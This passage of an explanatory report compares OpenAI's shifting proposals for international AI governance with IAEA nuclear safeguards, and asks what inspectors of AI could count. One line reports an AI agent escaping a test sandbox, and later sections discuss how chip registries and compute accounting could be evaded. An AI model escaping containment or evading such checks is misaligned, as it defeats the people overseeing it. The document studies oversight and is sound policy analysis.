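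Altman and Brockman's argument for a limit applies even to a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues what people want. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they wrote such a system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, better safety engineering would not be enough on its own, and someone would have to decide how large the gap between people and machines may become. OpenAI said society should make that decision.

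The November text leaves out the institution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories followed the rules, or what would happen if one broke them. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little unfair, since a duty to prove safeguards before each step would constrain companies if anyone enforced it, but under the published text each company could judge its own proof.

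Perplexity is also harder for outsiders to check than computing power, the measure suggested in 2023. An authority could estimate computing power partly from a developer's chips and electricity use, but to calculate perplexity it would have to run the model or trust the developer's figures.

### The requests compared

The table lists what OpenAI asked for in each text or speech. A dash means that no request of that kind is known.

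| Date and source | Standards | Evaluation | Incident reporting | Inspection or audit | Power to restrict | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, OpenAI | Yes | Tests of compliance | – | Yes, by an international authority | Yes, above a threshold | Covers any project above the threshold; no countries named |
| February 2026, Altman in New Delhi | – | – | Rapid response | – | – | – |
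| May 2026, Lehane's briefing | Yes, through the IAEA comparison | Through linked institutes | – | – | – | Countries including China, led by the US |
| 2 June 2026, OpenAI, rules for the US | Yes | Compulsory CAISI test | Compulsory | Annual audits and periodic assessments | CAISI could not block a release | Frontier developers under US law |
| 2 June 2026, OpenAI, international part | Compatible safety rules | Shared methods | Shared information and responses | Possible help with checking safeguards later | – | "Democratic nations" |
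| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | Yes | – | – | – | Coordinated slowdown, with no stated power to order it | Not specified |
| July 2026, Altman in the *Financial Times* | Yes, by comparison with aviation and finance | – | – | – | – | – |
| 9 September 2026, Lehane, international part | Yes | Common measures | – | – | Shared rules for slowing or stopping, with no enforcer | Not specified |
| 21 September 2026, OpenAI | Yes, for each government to adopt or not | Common measures | Yes, with shared severity levels | – | Standards would not be licences or approvals | Institutes in ten countries and the US; China not listed |
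| 23 September 2026, Altman at the UN | Yes | Common tests | Yes | Countries could verify compliance | – | Not specified |
| 30 November 2026, OpenAI | Yes | Perplexity and proof of safeguards | – | – | Limits on capability, with no enforcer | "Every frontier lab" |

The table has no column for shared benefits because OpenAI is not known to have asked for an international body to provide them in any of these texts. The company does say that AI's benefits should spread widely. Altman and Pachocki made it a goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", but OpenAI would supply it. OpenAI's proposals have no clear equivalent to technical cooperation, the IAEA's main attraction for many poorer members.

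OpenAI's proposed membership varied with the occasion. Lehane included China when he spoke to reporters on the day Trump reached Beijing, but OpenAI left China out three weeks later when addressing Congress. In November, the parties were companies instead of countries. "Every frontier lab" would presumably include Chinese developers as they approached the frontier, but a Chinese company could hardly sign such an agreement without its government's approval.

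### Did OpenAI give up on inspection?

This record could be read as a retreat from an agency with inspectors and the power to restrict AI, towards nonbinding standards. The September text best supports that reading. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the largest projects would "need to be subject to" an international authority, but in 2026 it assured governments that they could choose whether to adopt the standards.

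The June blueprint is weaker evidence of a retreat, even though it would not give CAISI the power to approve or block a release. CAISI is a national agency, and a company could in theory support a strong international authority while preferring a weak national tester. OpenAI had also become stricter about regulating current products. Its 2023 plan concerned superintelligence and exempted existing models, but in 2026 it asked for compulsory tests and yearly audits of models that it did not consider superintelligent.

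OpenAI's requests in September also roughly followed the order the founders had set out in 2023. Lehane wanted companies to start on voluntary standards immediately, Congress to pass compulsory national rules, and countries to make their approaches compatible. On this view, the September standards are an early stage, and the inspecting authority could still follow. But OpenAI no longer describes that last stage. In 2023 it listed powers for an agency it expected to need "eventually". By late 2026 it was discussing thresholds for superintelligence as a practical matter, but it had not repeated the list.

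The other evidence against a retreat varies in strength. The blueprint expresses only a hope about checking safeguards. Altman's mention of verifying compliance at the UN is firmer, but countries would do the verifying, and they could do it by comparing documents and test results without sending anyone into a laboratory. The calls in June, September and November for slowing development are much harder to reconcile with a steady retreat, because an agreed halt at a threshold would constrain developers more than any IAEA safety standard constrains a state.

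OpenAI seems to have become more willing to say that AI development may have to slow or stop, but less specific about who could make that happen. This may be partly because the White House resisted worldwide governance in 2026, and a proposal that asked the United States to lead had to be one the administration might accept. But thresholds for slowing or stopping need an enforcer more than building codes or incident reports do, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its market position.

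### Who gains from weak standards?

Some critics suspect OpenAI of self-interest. A company that will have to obey the rules benefits from weak ones, and international standards without legal force could make OpenAI look responsible while requiring little of it. Most of the early commentary on the June blueprint was about why OpenAI had written it, according to a markup of the document published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. OpenAI's motives matter in practice because Curi expected industry recommendations to strongly influence how Washington coordinates with China on AI risk.

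Parts of the blueprint support the charge. OpenAI asked that, once a federal framework was in place, Congress override state laws regulating the same frontier risks. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI also argued that states should not carry out highly technical reviews, which it thought federal experts could do better. There is a good case for this, since states have no access to classified systems. But together the two requests would move the most demanding reviews from the states to a federal agency that could not stop a release.

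In denying CAISI that power in the blueprint, OpenAI wrote only that developers should remain responsible for their release decisions and account for them through transparency and reporting. It asked separately that evaluations not discourage what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and learning from their use. It also wanted companies to remain free to share models with other evaluators, so that testing would not depend on "a single institutional gatekeeper". For the September standards, it pointed to aviation and finance, where countries share technical rules without giving up national authority. These positions are respectable, but one would also expect them from a company that wants to choose its own release dates.

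The best evidence for OpenAI's sincerity is its support for compulsory rules at home. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* described Lehane's September text as a list of requirements the company wanted imposed "on itself and its competitors". Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough given the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. The blueprint's audits and assessments would cost OpenAI money and expose its internal work to outsiders. OpenAI also opposed blanket legal protection for companies whose models cause severe harm.

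Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessment, AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic genes. He said OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. The change may well be genuine, but OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills at that point, because the legislature had already passed all four and only the governor's decision remained.

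Lehane openly gave a commercial reason for regulation. He argued that people and governments won't adopt AI they don't trust, so strong safeguards would help American companies sell it. Altman gave a democratic reason at the UN, saying that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. In November he and Brockman added a competitive reason, that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI said it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

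That last reason is an argument for strong rules, because a standard that rivals can ignore doesn't help a company that pauses. It also invites the opposite suspicion, that OpenAI wants strict rules because large companies can afford to comply with them and new competitors can't. Lehane answered that the requirements should apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in the existing leaders. Limiting the requirements to frontier laboratories would protect small developers, but a company trying to catch up would still face the full cost of compliance once it reached the frontier.

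A vote on a specific power would reveal more about OpenAI's motives than its essays can. If Congress or a group of governments proposed a regulator that could halt a model's training or release, OpenAI would have to choose between two of its positions. In June it opposed letting CAISI block releases, but in November it asked for capability limits that would have little effect unless someone had that kind of power.

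## How do IAEA inspections work, and how well have they worked?

Enforcing a limit requires a way to detect violations. For nuclear material, the IAEA looks for them mainly through bookkeeping. Inspectors try to establish whether the material a state has declared is there and whether the state has left anything out.

### Checking what a state has declared

Before nuclear material arrives at a new plant, the state sends the IAEA a description of the building, the material's route through it and the operator's measurement methods. Inspectors visit to check that the plant matches the description. They agree on points where the operator will measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the records, and a national authority uses them to report to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

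Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, and the records with the material itself. At an ordinary power reactor this is mostly counting, because the fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers. Instruments help to show that an assembly contains real fuel. Plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder have nothing to count, so inspectors weigh containers, measure the volume in tanks and send samples to a laboratory. At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator takes stock and works out a balance:

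material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the difference between recorded and measured nuclear material would be zero. In a real processing plant it almost never is, because powder sticks to equipment, waste is hard to measure and instruments have errors. A shortfall could therefore be the result of theft, a leak or a mistake.

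Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. Once they have measured the contents of a container, they can close it with a seal that would reveal tampering and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, they don't need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If inspectors lose it, they have to measure again, and they may never find out what happened while the container was unmonitored.

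The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary lists ways a state might cheat. The state could falsify records, replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the length of an inspection. It could also take amounts small enough to pass as measurement error, which is probably the hardest method to detect at a large plant.

### How much, and how soon?

Inspectors can't look for every missing gram, so the IAEA bases its detection goals on a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table combines those estimates with the detection goals reported in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

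| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
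| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested the other parts of the weapon. Such a state could finish the metal parts before inspectors were due, so the one-month goal is too slow for it. The agency may also set a longer goal for a state that has an Additional Protocol and where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

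According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the goals began in 1977 as estimates by an advisory group, which called them provisional guidelines, not requirements. Critics have long thought the quantities too large. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own planning. Moore estimates that halving the IAEA's figure would require about twice as many inspections, but this estimate is rough because the time between inspections depends more on how fast a state could convert the material than on the amount. A lower figure would still cost more, and the agency is short of money.

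### A worked example

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, are among the hardest places to inspect. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 8 tons of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is 0.1 per cent of that flow. If the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty on a year's balance is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

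To see what this means for an alarm, treat the 80 kg as a standard deviation and assume that the errors follow a bell curve. The IAEA's advisers recommended a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The alarm must then go off at a shortfall of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If someone stole 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, barely more than if nobody had stolen anything. Even a theft of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the theft has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

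smallest loss detected with 95% probability = (1.645 + 1.645) × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

By the IAEA's measure, that is enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs. Lyman cites a similar result from 1990, when Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula for Rokkasho and got 246 kg, which implies a slightly smaller flow of about 7,500 kg. In 2001 the IAEA still expected an uncertainty of 1 per cent at such plants. Instruments may have improved since, but even if they were ten times as accurate, the smallest detectable loss would be about 26 kg, still more than three significant quantities.

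Shorter accounting periods help because less plutonium passes through the plant between one balance and the next.

| Accounting period | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty of 1% | Smallest loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

Only the weekly balance would reliably detect a theft of 8 kg at once, and Miller reached the same conclusion. But the table leaves out the error in measuring what remains in the tanks and pipes at the end of each period, which matters more as the periods get shorter. A full stocktaking also takes about a week, so a plant could not do one every week and still operate. Operators instead estimate the contents of the equipment while it is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy.

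A patient thief could take about 150 g a week, which no single weekly balance would show. Adding up the year's 52 balances helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. The uncertainty on the total is then about 11 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is about 36 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every week, the errors don't cancel, and the smallest detectable loss rises back towards 263 kg. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms, with two or three a year from 52 tests if each has a 5 per cent chance of one.

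### What seals and sensors add

Because the balance alone can't reveal a small theft, inspectors also look for signs of someone moving the plutonium. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the IAEA began planning for this at Rokkasho in 1987, before construction, because it had learned at older plants how difficult it was to add equipment later. Inspectors judged slightly fewer than 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks to be relevant and took part in calibrating them. Sensors in such tanks track the level and density of the liquid, so an undeclared transfer should stand out. Inspectors also recorded the pipework in three dimensions with a laser scanner so they could later check whether anyone had changed it.

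The work exposed a fault in the tank where the operator makes the first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Air bubbles were collecting under metal sheaths and causing false pressure readings. An error in this measurement would have affected every later balance, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense.

Lyman was sceptical of the arrangement. The IAEA had agreed to share a laboratory with the plant's operator, which made tampering easier, and he had seen no report claiming that the system would meet the detection goals. The system's designers said that the most important factor in its success was open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator, but a government planning to divert plutonium would be unlikely to cooperate openly.

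Large discrepancies have occurred. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator thought that the missing powder had stuck to the inside of its equipment, but its instruments could measure the residue only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The agency wanted the operator to open the equipment, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

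A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government soon cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error. The government said most of the difference had gone into waste or decayed. Lyman doubted that anyone could know such amounts so precisely.

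At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities. The plant's operator had described its accounting as among the most advanced in the world, but the plant's safeguards staff didn't notice the first sign of the leak until March 2005, eight months after it began. The responsible inspectors, from the European nuclear agency Euratom, apparently didn't notice it any sooner. Nobody has shown that any plutonium from these plants went into a weapon.

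### Iraq and the search for hidden sites

Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at plants it had never declared. Better measurements at declared plants would not have exposed this work.

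The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They used intelligence from the United States and an Iraqi defector to decide where to look. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design and refused to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

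Iraq had also planned to use material that the agency was inspecting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build a single bomb. It hoped to do this before inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War ended the attempt.

Over the following years the IAEA removed Iraq's weapon-usable material and destroyed the main facilities. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme. The agency had missed Iraq's earlier weapons programme when it could visit only declared sites, but once it had wide access it correctly reported that the programme no longer existed.

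In response to Iraq, the IAEA started a reform programme in 1993, which produced the Additional Protocol in 1997. Inspectors also began to use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles' composition can show how the material was processed. Removing every particle from a building is very hard. Syria's past nuclear work had been under suspicion since Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007. In 2024 inspectors took samples at three places connected with that work, and found many particles of processed uranium at one of them (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

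Satellite images help inspectors choose where to ask for access. They can show new construction, steam from a cooling tower or fresh earth over a waste pit, but not what is happening inside a building or tunnel. Someone normally has to visit the site to collect environmental samples. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the extra powers in the Additional Protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find everything.

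### North Korea's plutonium

The new methods had an early success in North Korea, which admitted inspectors in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone last purified it. The results suggested several operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste should also have matched if they came from the same operation, but they didn't. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it admitted, although inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

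American satellite photographs then showed two sites near the plant that looked like hidden waste stores, and inspecting them could have settled the matter. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

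North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and confirmed the freeze for eight years, but the agency never resolved the original discrepancy. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty immediately. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

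Inspectors returned for a time under another deal, but they have had no access since 2009. The agency now watches mainly by satellite. In September 2025 Grossi reported that a reactor at Yongbyon was probably running. A steam plant serving the reprocessing laboratory had been working almost continuously, which suggested that North Korea was separating more plutonium. Analysts can only estimate the output from such signs.

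### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the main case in which inspectors checked that a country had given up finished nuclear weapons. It had built six from highly enriched uranium while it was outside the NPT and the IAEA had no right to inspect the plant that produced the uranium. A Soviet satellite spotted an underground test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, but the agency did not discover the bombs. The government dismantled them in secret and joined the treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993.

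Inspectors had already spent more than a year checking South Africa's declaration of its uranium. They now also had to find out whether the government had kept any bombs or bomb material. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declared stock. The figures did not match at first, but after further work the inspectors judged that the plant's likely output was consistent with the declaration. They also examined records of how the weapons had been dismantled, visited the workshops and watched as South Africa made the test shafts unusable.

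In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete or that any part of its weapons programme remained. Inspectors could reach this conclusion because the government wanted to be believed and gave them access to people, papers and buildings well beyond what its safeguards agreement required. But old production records can't account for every kilogram of nuclear material, so the conclusion depended partly on the inspectors' judgement of South Africa's openness.

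### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium before the attacks of June 2025. It calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Environmental samples had also revealed uranium traces that contributed to the Board's non-compliance finding of 12 June.

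On the same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. By the end of the month Grossi had withdrawn all inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president approved a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a national law could not cancel the country's obligations to the IAEA.

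Inspectors regained some access. They visited the Bushehr power plant before the Board met in September 2025. By November they had visited many of the facilities undamaged by the bombing, according to IAEA (2025). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) lists Bushehr as the only place inspected since the June attacks, but this seems to be wrong for 2025. In February 2026 the agency stopped all fieldwork in Iran because of the military conflict, and on 28 February the United States and Israel launched new strikes. Inspections resumed around the beginning of June, but only at Bushehr.

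Grossi told the Board in June that the agency could not properly carry out its duties anywhere in Iran except Bushehr (IAEA, 2026). Bushehr is the least worrying of Iran's main sites, since it runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. At the bombed sites, the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of the nuclear material there.

Diplomacy briefly seemed likely to reopen the other sites to inspectors. In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war that recognised a role for the IAEA. At a press conference the next morning, recorded in UN Web TV's *Press Conference* (2026), a journalist asked Grossi about plans to dilute Iran's enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, and he said the technical work was only starting. A week later he said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA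 chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

By 19 November, inspections had not resumed at any of the bombed sites in Iran. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, but they had not seen Iran's for 17 months. They had never visited the new enrichment plant at Isfahan and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

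Iran's government said that it would resume its safeguards duties once conditions allowed, but that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran also asked the agency to protect confidential information, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for details of its nuclear programme.

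Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, and these complaints are convenient for a government that may have something to hide. But they point to a real problem, because inspectors need to know exactly where a state keeps its most sensitive material, and an enemy planning an air strike would want the same information. Iran has accused the IAEA of complicity in the 2025 attacks. Even if the accusation is false, any government that expects to be bombed will be reluctant to tell inspectors where its uranium is.

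### Has the IAEA failed?

Critics can point out that inspectors missed a weapons programme in Iraq, that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and that nobody has verified Iran's large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. The IAEA's defenders usually reply that enforcement is up to governments. "Our job is to establish and provide facts," its director general, Rafael Grossi, told a Polish newspaper after the 2025 attacks on Iran, as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

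That defence is strongest for North Korea. Inspectors found the false declaration within months of their first visit, and the agency reported it while North Korea was still a member of the treaty. The United States and other governments then had more than a decade to prevent a bomb test. They froze the plutonium programme for much of that time but did not end it.

The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Governments had written rules that concentrated its inspections on declared material, and member states with spy satellites had not seen the whole programme either. But inspectors had been visiting Tuwaitha, one of the programme's sites, for years without raising an alarm.

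The agency was also slow to press some of its findings. Lyman argued that it was so reluctant to treat unexplained discrepancies as violations that some remained unresolved for years or decades. He would accept more false alarms, as travellers do at airports. He has a point, but a false accusation of bomb-making is much more serious than a bag search, and a state that suffered several might stop cooperating. At the Tokai fuel factory, the operator gave way only after outsiders published the discrepancy. The dispute had never reached governments as a violation, so their enforcement was not the obstacle.

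In Iran, detection and enforcement have been hard to separate, because inspectors need access to detect anything and only governments can put enough pressure on a state to provide it. When that pressure fails, the IAEA loses both its knowledge of the nuclear material and its hope of a remedy. Bombing has not restored that knowledge. It badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also ended regular measurements of the uranium that most worried the attacking countries.

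The agency's successes are harder to count, because a government that decides against cheating leaves no evidence. No state is known to have built a nuclear weapon from material that was under IAEA safeguards at the time. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT, left it and tested a bomb. Fear of detection is probably part of the reason more countries haven't built a bomb, but so are American military protection, the cost of a weapons programme and the fact that most governments don't want one. The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable".

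## What could inspectors measure in AI?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of them. Both are hard to produce in a form that works in a bomb, and inspectors can measure them. Inspectors of AI would need to find something with similar properties.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has a counterpart to fissile material that inspectors could measure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some compare advanced chips to fissile material, because both are essential inputs that governments can try to control at the source. Critics reply that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that nobody can predict its development. Both sides have a point, because training a frontier model requires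 buildings full of machines, but the resulting model is a computer file.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Countable? | Visible from outside? | Closely tied to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Yes | Yes, by weight | Partly, through the plants that make them | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Yes, for now | Yes | No, once delivered | Weakly, since most do harmless work |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly, since the building doesn't reveal its use |
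| Training compute | Only at the frontier | Yes, with good records | Only as an upper limit | Fairly closely, but less each year |
| Model weights | No, once someone publishes or steals them | No | No | Yes |
| Capability in tests | Not applicable | Only by running the model | No | Most closely, if the tests work |

Inspectors could count chips and buildings most easily, but the danger depends more directly on models' weights and capabilities. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements try to infer facts about the models from the hardware.

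### Counting chips

AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations at once. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the supply of these chips is more concentrated than that of fissile material. The dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

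Belfield proposes giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and entering it in a registry. Auditors would follow chips from owner to owner and check some of them at random. This would be much easier than accounting for plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where some of the material sticks to the inside of pipes.

Random checks would also need few visits to each building. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved some of them elsewhere. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors would need to look for this many, chosen at random:

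chips to check = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)

Eight checks would be enough if 32,000 chips were missing, 54 if 5,400 were missing, and about 330 if 900 were missing. A small team could do any of these in a few days. The method fails if the company can forge identifiers or borrow chips from another site for the inspection. Nuclear inspectors already look for this kind of borrowing.

A registry would be much less useful for tracking chips that never entered it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. A registry would also miss chips sold before it began, unless owners declared them, and any that a country made for itself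 outside the agreement. Iraq exploited the same gap in nuclear safeguards.

### Data centres and their electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 32,000 chips needs about 45 megawatts. The largest AI sites need around a gigawatt, as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. These sites have substations, rows of cooling units and planning records. Independent researchers already use satellite photographs and building permits to estimate the power capacity of major sites.

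Inspectors could concentrate on the United States, which has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters, and China, which has about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes takes from the research organisation Epoch AI. If both governments agreed, inspectors could examine about nine-tenths of that capacity.

A photograph of a data centre can't show what its computers are doing. The same machines can train a frontier model in March and answer customers' questions in April. An enrichment plant has a much narrower range of uses, so inspectors have good reason for alarm if they find one that a state has not declared. An undeclared data centre would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because businesses build data centres for many ordinary purposes.

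### Training compute as a significant quantity

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, links the hardware to the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Belfield explains that governments chose compute over capability because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only afterwards.

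Inspectors could balance compute much as they balance nuclear material:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − declared training − other declared use − idle time

The sum works because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations in an hour. But a chip-hour leaves no physical trace. Inspectors in South Africa could compare years of production records with a stock of uranium that still existed. At a data centre, the only record of last year's calculations is the logs the operator kept, so inspectors would need to protect those logs against tampering from the start.

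An H100 chip running at roughly 40 per cent of its theoretical peak delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, so a developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, or about 8,000 to finish in a year.

The number falls as developers find better ways to train. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its algorithms b:

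C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). With central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about six. The table applies this factor to the example.

| To reach the same capability | At the start | After one year | After two years |
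|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, if algorithms become six times as efficient each year | 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Electricity needed | 45 MW | 7.5 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Chips needed if efficiency rises fourfold each year | 32,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips needed if efficiency rises twentyfold each year | 32,000 | 1,600 | 80 |
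| Plutonium in one significant quantity | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |

After one year, the smuggling network in the Justice Department's case could have supplied nearly enough chips for the cluster. After two years, the cluster would use no more electricity than a hospital might and would not stand out in a satellite photograph. A significant quantity of plutonium does not shrink in this way, because it depends on the physics of a chain reaction.

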